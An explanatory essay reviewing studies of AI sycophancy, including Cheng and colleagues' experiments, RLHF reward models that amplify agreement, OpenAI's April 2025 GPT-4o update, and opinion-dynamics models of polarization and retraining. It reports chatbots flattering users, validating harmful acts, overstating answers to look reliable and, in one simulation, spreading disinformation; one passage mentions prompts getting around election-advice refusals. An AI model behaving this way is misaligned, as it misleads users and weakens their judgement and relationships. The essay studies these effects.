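*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, is about personal quarrels. The researchers first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A third set contained thousands of statements about deceptive, irresponsible or otherwise potentially harmful acts, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

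Cheng and colleagues used no Reddit posts in which readers had sided with the writer, so the Reddit figure does not measure how often models condemn people who did nothing wrong. In the other two sets, they counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's actions, and many replies did neither.

They then tested the effect on people in two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a single AI reply. On a seven-point scale, those who read an endorsement rated themselves about two points more in the right than those told they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. People who talked to the sycophantic version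 felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour.

The sycophantic version mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. This may partly explain the effect, and it resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments. A warmer or more mechanical style made no difference to participants' judgements of themselves. The Decoder describes a further experiment in which learning that an AI had written the reply did not protect people from the effect.

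Explicit warnings did not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they felt about as sure they were right as people who saw no banner and were no more willing to make amends. Every group talked to the sycophantic version, so the study tested the warnings and did not repeat the original comparison.

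This result fits poorly with the theory that users discount the slant they expect, because a warning should lead them to expect more slant and discount more. Either these users had already allowed for the slant, or knowing about it did not help them discount it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works partly by making people feel understood, and the banners did not reduce that feeling. They also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce overconfidence after political discussions.

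### Compared with what?

In Cheng and colleagues' conversations about real conflicts, participants' average rating of being in the right was roughly 5.2 after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. There was no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether consulting a sycophantic assistant is worse than consulting nobody. If people who talked to nobody would have averaged 4.7, the sycophantic version raised their conviction by half a point and the critical one lowered it by the same amount. If they would have averaged 5.2 anyway, the sycophantic version had no effect and the criticism caused the whole difference. The study does show convincingly that the two versions have different effects, which matters to a developer choosing between them.

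In the thirty-task experiment, the apparent effect of sycophancy depends on the comparison group. Compared with no chat, the standard assistant narrowed the gap, and the more sycophantic assistant barely changed it. But the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the standard one, so a study with only those two groups could have reported that sycophancy widens the gap.

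| Experiment | Sycophantic assistant | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Standard | No chat | Decisions 0.22 SD closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to boost confidence | No chat | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to boost confidence | Standard assistant | Decisions 0.18 SD further apart |
| Rathje and colleagues | Standard | Chat about pets | No effect on political attitudes |
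| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Attitudes more extreme and more certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to approve | Assistant told to disapprove | About 1 point more in the right (of 7) |

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a supplementary experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, nor were they worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism accounts for a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

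The choice of comparison group does not fully explain why the results differ. Conlon and Schwardmann tested standard models against groups that received no AI advice on the question, as did Rathje and colleagues, but only Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence. The subject may explain the difference. Most people have heard the main arguments about abortion many times, but few have worked out how much to save when next season's rainfall is uncertain, so an assistant has more to teach them about saving. When an assistant has heard only the user's side of a private quarrel, it can offer little besides approval or disapproval.

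Some evidence counts against this explanation, because within the thirty tasks, convergence did not differ significantly between moral and other questions, or between questions with a correct answer and those without. The subject may matter only when people have already taken sides in public. Differences in measurement could also contribute, since participants in the thirty-task experiment made decisions, many of them with money at stake, while those in the political experiments gave ratings, which they could exaggerate without consequence.

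### How much agreement people like

The experiments also appear to disagree about whether people want sycophancy. In the conversations about real conflicts, participants rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred validating chatbots to disagreeing ones and chose them when they could. People also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had deliberately slanted both.

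Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants slightly disliked additional sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the standard one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same assistant for a later task, but this difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence. Some of these choices took effect in the experiment, whereas the willingness to reuse a chatbot after a quarrel was only a stated intention.

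These findings would make sense if people prefer agreement to contradiction but gain little from agreement beyond what ordinary models already provide. In one of the five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. When asked why, those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

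A comparison with a chatbot that calls users' behaviour unjustified does not show whether they would accept somewhat less agreement than they get now, which a developer would want to know. The choice experiment does not show this either, because a second step removed any remaining validation from the neutral chatbot's replies and probably made it plainer than most commercial products.

### Weeks instead of minutes

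The conversations described so far lasted minutes, whereas the spirals in the theoretical models develop over many rounds. The longest test of sycophancy itself is another experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal decisions with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

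Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Certainty did not increase over the three weeks. Intellectual humility did not decline either, and participants did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found inflated self-ratings after brief conversations. This is evidence that typical users do not grow steadily more confident, but it is weaker evidence about products that remember their users, because the chatbot began each session with no record of the earlier ones. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier statements had the most lasting influence in the logs they analysed.

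Relationships with other people changed more. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to take personal questions to the chatbot instead of friends and family, and less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they did not spend measurably less time with others. In the earlier model, an assistant that merely echoes its users increases disagreement if it replaces conversation with other people. Total social time may be too crude a measure of this replacement, because people could see their friends as often as before without bringing up a problem they had discussed with the chatbot. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked their problem through.

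Political experiments of similar length have studied persuasion rather than sycophancy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid people to use it regularly. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations among the 2,566 people who completed the final survey. Some of those who had used the ordinary version then had a single openly persuasive conversation, as in most persuasion experiments, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

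Part of the difference came from how rarely the subject arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never encountered it. The mentions were also weak. Even among people who received at least one argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Passages naming basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

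Experiments on sycophancy share the first problem, because they require every participant to discuss the chosen subject. If people seldom discuss politics with an assistant, its effect on their political opinions will be smaller in ordinary use. But the tenfold ratio does not apply directly to sycophancy, because the user, not the assistant, raises the subject and supplies the opinion. Users may also be less likely to resist a sycophantic assistant. Those whose chatbot quietly argued against them rated it as more biased and were less willing to continue with it, whereas people tend to see a validating chatbot as fair.

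### From separate individuals to a society

In the thirty-task experiment, participants without a chat went straight to their final decision, though in everyday life many of them might have asked a friend first. The result is therefore better evidence of how consulting an assistant differs from consulting nobody than of how it differs from consulting other people.

The measured convergence is compatible with assistants that leave a society more divided than conversation would, and with assistants that leave it less divided. For a rough calculation, suppose participants averaged the assistant's answer with their own view and gave the answer a weight of w. The gap between opposite leanings then shrinks to 1 − w(1 − k) of its former size, where k is the response slope. In the experiment it shrank to 0.79 of its former size, so w(1 − k) was 0.21. If participants gave the assistant's answer 30%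 of the weight, k was 0.3. If they gave it 80%, k was about 0.74. In the earlier example of two camps, replacing conversation with an assistant increased disagreement when k was above 0.6, which lies between these two values.

The experiments also did not track what happened when participants passed their new opinions on to other people. Suppose, in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, that people have a stubbornness of 0.3 and assistants add 0.1 points to what everyone hears, all in the same direction. The average opinion eventually shifts by 0.23 points, because people repeat the change to one another. If the assistants instead push two camps 0.1 points in opposite directions, each camp shifts by only 0.12 points, because conversation between the camps cancels part of the change. People who never talk to each other would shift by 0.07 points in both cases. Experiments on separate individuals may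 therefore underestimate a common drift in opinion by more than they underestimate polarization.

These comparisons can also miss homogenization. The figure of 0.22 compares the average decisions of two groups, so it would be the same whether answers within a group had converged on the one the assistant favoured or become more varied. An average over thirty tasks also can't show whether the assistant pushed everyone in the same direction, because the "higher" option meant generosity in one task and a larger tax bill in another.

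Random assignment also prevents people from choosing their own assistant. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes being contradicted can switch to another product, and a developer who notices this can change the next version. The experiments measured people's preference for agreement but kept the assistants fixed, so they could not observe how that preference would change the assistants.

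## How user ratings, competition and choice of assistant change the degree of agreement

An assistant's response slope, k, can change with every release because developers train new versions partly on user ratings and compete for users who can leave for another product. Even if no assistant changes, switching between them changes which answers each part of the population gets.

### How ratings reward agreement

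Developers usually train an assistant on human preferences in two stages. First, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model is trained to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring replies, but applies a penalty of β for each unit of drift from the starting model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the result of this training. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (They use β for the inverse of this price.) Suppose two replies are equally good, but one agrees with the user and raters' liking for agreement adds a bonus b to its score. The odds of the agreeing reply are then multiplied by

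exp(b/β)

compared with the same training without the bonus. If b is 0.2 and β is 0.1, this is exp(2), or about 7.4. An assistant that would otherwise agree 20% of the time now agrees 65% of the time.

In the usual kind of reward model, a bonus of 0.2 means that raters who would otherwise be evenly split choose the agreeing reply only 55% of the time. But if the agreeing reply repeats the user's opinion and the other states the assistant's neutral point, k equals the probability of agreeing, so it rises from 0.2 to 0.65. A five-point bias among raters would therefore be enough to push k above 0.6, the level beyond which assistants that replaced conversation increased disagreement in the earlier example of two camps.

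A penalty for inaccuracy can outweigh the bonus for agreement. If raters also take 0.3 off the score of a false reply, agreeing with a false belief lowers the reply's score by 0.1 overall, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.37. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. Many political questions have no agreed right answer, so the penalty for inaccuracy probably offsets less of the bonus there.

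The effect of the bonus also depends on the starting model. If the model agrees with a claim only once in a thousand replies, the same bonus raises that rate to less than 1%. This may help explain why most assistants in Timoneda's audit gave everyone the same firm answers about climate change and Nazism.

Raters who reward agreement with whatever the user thinks increase k but don't necessarily move the neutral point, ν. Raters who reward agreement with their own views move ν if they are not the users and lean the same way. When users rate the replies to their own prompts, the two kinds of reward are the same. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies.

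They also derive a penalty for agreeing replies that is just large enough to cancel the effect of the bonus, which is 0.2 in the example. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an assistant agrees by leaving things out, as the models tested by Fu and colleagues often did. The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, and nobody can establish that for an opinion about how high taxes should be.

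Much of the early evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance that people preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, so the five points in the example are near the top of the range.

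Optimizing replies for the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Sycophancy was present before this stage of training, so ratings were not its only source.

Those assistants are now several generations old, and sycophancy has not grown steadily since. Conlon and Schwardmann's audit of 102 models found no upward trend after 2024. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave three generations of Google's Gemini 350 prompts designed to elicit flattery or agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, average sycophancy without special instructions rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, but the best model of generation 3.0 scored about the same as the best of 2.0. Across all the models, a short instruction to challenge false premises reduced the average from 2.21 to 1.16. A Gemini model scored the responses, but a check with another company's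 model also supported the comparison between generations.

The remaining sycophancy varies by topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings probably made an assistant more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

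OpenAI published two accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies to their own prompts. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

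This can change behaviour sharply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal lowers the score of an agreeing reply by 0.1. The update halves the weight of that signal and adds a thumbs-up bonus of 0.2, so the net effect on the score goes from −0.1 to +0.15. If β is 0.1 and the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the trained model agrees 53% of the time after the update, up from 8% before it.

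OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. It had used user approval in both training and testing the model, and such a test is poorly suited to detecting a model that has learned to win approval.

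Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then announced that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user tests look good
- invite some users to try certain versions before release
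- give more weight to long-term satisfaction
- let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so the size of the thumbs-up data's effect is unknown. The episode shows that a company can reverse an obvious rise in sycophancy within days. A slight increase in agreement on political questions would be much harder to notice.

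### Competing to look reliable

Even if ratings stopped rewarding agreement, companies could still gain from it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that advertises a very reliable assistant. A user does not know whether the assistant is equally reliable on her subject, and judges this from its answers. The company wants her to think so, because she may otherwise leave. When the company trains the assistant, it therefore commits to a rule for turning the assistant's assessments into answers.

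In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, an assistant as reliable as advertised would move 97% of the way from the user's expectation to what its evidence indicates. The actual assistant has weaker evidence on this subject and should move only 30% of the way. If the evidence indicates a value 10 points above the user's expectation, the honest answer is 9.7 points above it for the advertised assistant and 3 points above it for the actual one. Honest answers this close to what users expect reveal that the assistant is less reliable than advertised, so the company gains by making it overstate its disagreement with the user. Cheng and Reshidi call this exaggeration, but an assistant with k above 1 does the opposite and exaggerates the user's own view.

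If the user checks every answer with the same probability, regardless of what it says, their formula gives these results:

| Share of answers the user checks | Points by which the answer exceeds her expectation | Implied response slope k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 0.46 |
| A quarter | 3.6 | 0.64 |
| All | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Honest answer, for comparison | 3.0 | 0.70 |

The last column, which extends their model, compares users with different expectations who ask about the same evidence. Even the honest answer has a slope of 0.70, because the assistant treats the user's view as information and gives it 70% of the weight. Checking makes the answers more honest but never completely removes the overstatement.

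People may instead accept an answer they expected and look up one that surprises them. A check harms the weaker assistant's reputation even when it has answered honestly, because its answers tend to be further from the truth than the advertised assistant's. The company therefore gains by keeping answers close to the user's view, because she rarely checks those. In the example, the chance of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. The company does best by moving about 85% of the assistant's assessments toward the user's view and overstating the rest.

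The model predicts more sycophancy when users are much more likely to check answers that surprise them and the company advertises very high reliability. It predicts little sycophancy when the assistant is almost as reliable as advertised. Sycophancy also fades when the assistant has almost no information about the subject, because its honest answers then cluster so tightly around users' expectations that the company has to spread them out.

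Politics seems likely to produce the kind of checking that leads to sycophancy, since people often scrutinize unwelcome claims more than welcome ones. But the model assumes that checking a claim reveals the truth, which makes sense for how many jobs a tax eliminated but not for whether the tax was fair. It also assumes that users know the company's policy and draw the correct statistical conclusions from it. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study in which AI models accepted a supposed expert's wrong answers more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That fits their prediction that sycophancy varies by topic, but the same pattern would appear if raters could spot errors more easily in arithmetic than in law.

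Competition among companies can also help users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user can sometimes do as well with many differently biased models as with one that fully shares her aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to many users with different preferences who choose among self-interested providers. If the providers' aims together fit users' interests well enough, and each provider can tailor its assistant to each user, everyone gets results comparable to those from a perfectly aligned model. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, the assistants can be uninformative even when the providers' aims fit users' interests equally well.

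These users choose assistants according to how well their decisions turn out, but audiences that reward whatever persuades them can push companies the other way. In simulations by El and Zou (2025), described in *Moloch's Bargain*, training models to win votes increased their vote share by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Competition is more likely to reduce sycophancy about tax returns than about tax policy, because following bad advice on a return may lead to a fine, while a mistaken view of policy rarely harms the person who holds it.

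### When users' tastes change with the assistant

The effect of competition also depends on how users respond to agreement over time. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, the assistant's tendency to echo the user is fixed. Gallacher's *When Conformity Becomes Structural* (2026), which they cite, instead links the AI's conformity to the user's overconfidence, so that each can increase the other.

A simple rule, which is not Gallacher's own, shows when such a loop leads to more agreement. Suppose users accustomed to a slope of k come to prefer a slope of 0.3 + hk, and each new version gives them what they preferred under the last one. The number h measures how much their taste for agreement depends on the agreement they already get. The slope settles at

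0.3 / (1 − h)

If h is 0.5, successive versions have slopes of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, approaching 0.6. If h is 0.7, the slope approaches 1. If h is 1 or more, the slope keeps rising until something outside the rule stops it. If users become suspicious of an assistant that agrees too much, as the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations do, h is negative. With h at −0.5, the slope settles at 0.2.

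Nobody has measured h. In the three-week experiment described earlier, users of a sycophantic chatbot did not become more certain of their views, but they did become more inclined to take personal questions to it. The reversals at OpenAI and Google are also evidence against a loop that always leads to more agreement.

Users also differ in how they feel about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found positive feelings about it in about 10% of discussions, while some other users said it had damaged their trust in the chatbot. These differences affect a product's ratings because only the people who stay with it continue to rate it. Suppose half of an assistant's users prefer a slope of 0.2 and half prefer 0.8, so the developer settles on 0.5. If the first half leave for a competitor, the remaining users' ratings push the slope to 0.8,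 although no one's taste has changed.

### Choosing an assistant by its politics

People might also choose assistants that share their politics. The models behind the leading products can differ greatly when a user forces them to take sides. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the research studio Convovo that covered nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. Convovo told each model to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

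The test used the interface for software developers, as the consumer apps refused to answer. OpenAI objected that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian-language article on the study, reports that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely similar recommendations. Forced choices exaggerate the difference between the models' ordinary answers, because a slight leaning can decide every race the same way. But they do suggest that the two models have neutral points on opposite sides of the middle.

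To see what follows if people sort themselves between such assistants, take the two camps that start at −2 and +2, with a stubbornness of 0.3, a neighbour similarity of 0.6 and a use share of 0.2. One assistant always answers −3 and the other always answers +3. Neither is sycophantic, since k is 0 for both. The camp on the right settles where

x = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.6x + 0.2 × n)

Here the right-hand camp settles at x and the other camp at −x, and n is the average answer that members of the right-hand camp get from their assistants. If they all use the assistant on the right, n is 3. If only 60% do and the rest use the assistant on the left, which answers −3, n is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3, or 0.6.

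| Share of each camp using the assistant on its own side | Final gap between the camps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.81 |
| 60% | 2.06 |
| 80% | 2.57 |
| 100% | 3.07 |
| No assistants | 2.07 |

When people don't choose assistants by camp, the assistants bring the camps closer together than conversation alone would. Once slightly more than 60% of each camp use the assistant on their own side, the camps end up further apart than they would without AI, even though each assistant still gives all its users the same answer.

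Sycophancy can reduce this effect. If both assistants had a slope of 0.5, complete sorting would produce a gap of 2.73 instead of 3.07, because each assistant would move from its own extreme position toward the more moderate opinions of its users. If the assistants' neutral points were closer to the middle than their users' opinions, sycophancy would widen the gap.

Surveys show little sign so far that voters choose different assistants according to party. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* reports that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, and that the ranking of assistants was the same in both parties. ChatGPT's lead also limits how much sorting is possible. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 44% of American adults said they used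 ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. These figures do not show how much each person uses each product, or which one they ask about politics.

Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* found a partisan split in the tools that campaigns use, with Democrats favoring Claude. This is some evidence of sorting among political professionals, but they may choose software for reasons that don't apply to voters.

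Democrats and Republicans may differ more in how much they use AI than in which assistant they choose. The two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats have since become much more negative and Republicans more positive. Democrats nevertheless use AI more at work. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used it at least weekly in late 2025, but the difference disappeared after they accounted for education, industry and occupation. If the gap comes from people's jobs, the parties are still exposed to different amounts of AI, but the gap would not show that people choose AI for political reasons.

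A small rival to a dominant assistant can cancel the convergence that a single assistant would produce, while the average opinion still moves toward the dominant assistant's view. Suppose everyone in the left-hand camp and 80% of the right-hand camp use the assistant that answers −3, while the remaining 20% of the right-hand camp use the one that answers +3. The gap between the camps is again 2.06, almost the same as without assistants, but the average opinion moves from 0 to about −0.76.

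Users of the same assistant can also get different political answers. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterms from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations switched on and then off. Memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The answers differed mostly in emphasis, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. These preliminary results suggest that ChatGPT's memory separates users far less than splitting them completely between the two assistants in the example would.

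Either kind of sorting affects opinions only to the extent that people ask assistants about politics. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of American adults did so, though the Algorithms+Elections Project cites another survey that found 40%. In the example, complete sorting would make the gap almost 50% larger than it would be without assistants if they supplied 20% of outside influence, but only about 5% larger if they supplied 2%.

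## Retraining a shared model on its users' opinions

In the examples so far, each assistant's neutral point has stayed where its developer put it, but retraining can move it. If a developer trains the next version on conversations with the current one, the new neutral point depends partly on the opinions that users express, which the current version has already influenced. Training on what users write can change which view an assistant leans toward, whereas training on their ratings mainly changes how strongly it agrees with them.

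### Which conversations providers train on

The largest providers train on consumer conversations. OpenAI may use what individuals write in ChatGPT to train its models unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). By default, it does not train on data from business customers or from developers who use its API.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a setting called "Keep activity" controls whether Google uses a person's future chats to improve its models. Google does not train on temporary chats. But even when the setting is off, if a user sends feedback about a reply, Google may use it along with the user's last 24 hours of chats.

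Anthropic used to train on users' chats only if they had opted in. In 2025 it began using chats unless users opt out (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025). It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

These policies make a retraining loop possible, but they do not show how much users' opinions affect the next model. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Good Morning America that outsiders don't really know what companies remove from the data or how they clean it, as reported in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Under these policies, the data are probably unrepresentative, because they leave out people who opt out, most business use and everyone who doesn't use an assistant, and may give extra weight to people who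 send feedback.

### A neutral point that follows its users

Whether the data are representative matters a great deal in the Friedkin–Johnsen model with assistants. Let the stubbornness λ be 0.3, the use share a be 0.2 and the response slope k be 0.5. Once opinions have settled under a given version, the population's average opinion is

0.81 × initial average + 0.19 × neutral point

If the initial average opinion is 0 and the developer gives the first version a neutral point of 3, the average settles at 0.57. If the developer then trains the second version on a representative sample of these opinions, its neutral point is 0.57 and the average falls to 0.11. A third version trained the same way brings it to 0.02. Retraining on representative data therefore gradually removes the first version's lean and returns the average to its initial value, because people's initial opinions keep pulling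 the average back and the developer no longer sets the neutral point independently of users' opinions.

Now suppose the data over-represent some users, so that each version's neutral point is δ above the population's current average. The average then shifts by

(1 − λ)a(1 − k)δ / λ

This is 0.23δ when λ is 0.3 and 1.9δ when λ is 0.05. The table shows how the shift builds up if each version stays in use until opinions settle.

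| Versions released | Shift when λ = 0.3 | Shift when λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19δ | 0.66δ |
| 2 | 0.22δ | 1.08δ |
| 5 | 0.23δ | 1.67δ |
| 10 | 0.23δ | 1.87δ |
| No limit | 0.23δ | 1.9δ |

Without retraining, an assistant cannot move the average by more than δ, because its neutral point stays fixed. Each retraining moves the neutral point ahead of the average. When λ is 0.05, the neutral point ends up 2.9δ from the population's initial average.

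Sycophancy reduces this drift. When λ is 0.3, the final shift is 0.47δ if the assistant gives everyone the same answer (k = 0), but only 0.09δ if k is 0.8. The more an assistant repeats each user's opinion, the less of the bias in its training data it passes on. In this model, the neutral point doesn't affect the gap between two camps, because it shifts both equally. Retraining a shared model therefore shifts the population's opinions overall, but the response slope still determines the size of the gap.

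Even with a multiplier of 1.9, the shift in the average may be small, because the bias itself may shrink as people come to agree. If the two camps start at −2 and +2, with a neighbour similarity of 0.6, and the right-hand camp writes 60% of the training data, the neutral point is above the average by a tenth of the gap between the camps. When λ is 0.3, the gap settles at 2.02 points, so the bias δ is 0.20 and the average shifts by 0.05. When λ is 0.05, the multiplier is eight times larger, but the gap is only 0.45 points, so δ is 0.04 and the average shifts by 0.08.

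A large drift requires a bias that persists even when users agree. Such a bias could arise if reviewers always preferred replies slightly to one side of whatever the data contained. Google's reviewers, for example, suggest better replies, which the company uses to improve its models. Nothing in the notice indicates that they favour one side, but a small, consistent preference would have the effect of a constant δ.

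The model also assumes that people's initial opinions never change. Someone who formed her views on taxes before chatbots existed may keep returning to them, but a person who first thinks about taxes after ten versions of an assistant have come out has no earlier view to return to. If everyone's initial opinion were reset to their current one before each release, the average would move by another 0.19δ with every version, even when λ is 0.3, and would never settle. As one generation replaces another, real populations probably fall between these two cases.

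### Predicting each person's opinion

In the calculation above, all users share one neutral point. A platform can instead predict each user's opinion and show her content that matches the prediction. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, add such a platform to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each round has three steps:

1. The platform shows every person content that matches its prediction of their opinion. The person begins the round with a mixture of their innate opinion, which never changes, and the prediction.
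2. People talk to one another, and their starting point for the round keeps a fixed weight throughout.
3. The platform observes the resulting opinions and retrains on them.

A platform that predicts perfectly reduces disagreement, even though it only shows people what they already think. Suppose the camps at −2 and +2 talk as before, so that conversation leaves 0.52 of any gap, and the prediction makes up half of each person's starting point. After the first round, the right-hand camp is at 1.03. The platform now predicts 1.03, so the camp starts the second round at 1.52, halfway between 2 and 1.03. Conversation brings it to 0.78. Further rounds bring it to 0.72 and then 0.70, where it stays.

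The platform reduces disagreement because its prediction carries the moderating effect of earlier conversations into the next round. If c is the weight of the prediction and F is the fraction of the gap that conversation leaves, the final fraction is

(1 − c)F / (1 − cF)

With F at 0.52, this is 0.35 when c is 0.5 and 0.10 when c is 0.9. As c approaches 1, everyone approaches the same opinion, however stubborn they are in conversation. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens in any connected network where everyone gives some weight to both their peers and their own starting point. If everyone also has the same number of contacts and the same weights, the average opinion does not change.

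ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, concludes that even perfectly accurate predictions have a powerful homogenizing effect on public opinion. But the effect depends on what the predictions replace. In the researchers' model, predictions replace some of the weight people give to their innate opinions, and people talk to one another as much as before. If predictions replaced some of that conversation instead, they would leave people further apart, as the exact echo did in the earlier example.

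Retraining can also let people influence others they never talk to. In another version of the model, the platform observes only some people and shows everyone else their average opinion. Suppose Dana is at −2, ignores her acquaintances' opinions and is not among the people observed. If the observed people's average is 1 and the prediction has a weight of one half, she ends up at −0.5. If that average changes, her opinion changes too, although she has never listened to any of them. When everyone relies entirely on the platform, this influence is enough to produce consensus, even if people like Dana ignore their peers.

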